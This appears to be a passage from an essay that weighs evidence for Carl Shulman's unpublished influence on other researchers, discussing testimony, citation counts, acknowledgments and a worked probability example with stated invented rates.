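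The most useful testimony may be an anecdote from 2011, because it dates from the time. One person remarks to another that there is something odd about talking to Shulman, and they agree that "he speaks only facts". A LessWrong reader added that he had once absorbed facts from Shulman for an hour over Skype and found it informative. These accounts support the idea that people learned a lot from Shulman in conversation, but they don't show that what he told them was original. A person known for reciting facts is presumably passing on a good deal of other people's work.

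### Why citation counts settle so little

A citation count measures references from one publication to another, so Shulman's would include the reference to the race model in the Oxford paper and Bostrom's references to the 2010 working papers. It would not include Omohundro's remarks, Chalmers's footnote or the GiveWell interview. A search for Shulman's name can also miss mentions of him, because the transcript of Omohundro's talk and the list of founders both spell it "Schulman".

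Other people also sometimes write up Shulman's ideas. Open Philanthropy later paid a researcher to write posts based on interviews with him, including one on the Great Filter. The posts credit Shulman for the ideas, but anyone who cites them will cite the researcher.

A low citation count is therefore poor evidence that Shulman had little influence, but it doesn't show that he had a lot. Authors may leave him uncited whether they took an idea from a private conversation with him or never spoke to him. A claim that a book depends on his unpublished advice is hard to disprove, because it is consistent with both a missing citation and a brief acknowledgment.

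Being thanked is also weak evidence of a large contribution. Suppose authors thank 95 per cent of the people whose comments changed a paper a great deal, and 80 per cent of those whose comments changed it slightly. If the two kinds are equally common, learning that someone was thanked raises the probability of a large contribution from 50 per cent to only 54. Credit for a particular idea is stronger evidence. If authors give such credit to one in five major contributors but only one in fifty minor ones, it raises the probability to 91 per cent. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why Omohundro's statement is much stronger evidence than a place in a list of 37 names.

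Testimony about Shulman's influence is biased in his favor, because people who found his advice unhelpful have little reason to say so in public. Hosts who interview him for several hours also usually already think he is worth hearing.

Old emails and dated comments on drafts could settle some of these cases, as a 1998 mailing-list message did for one of Bostrom's ideas. They could also show what Shulman learned from the people he advised.
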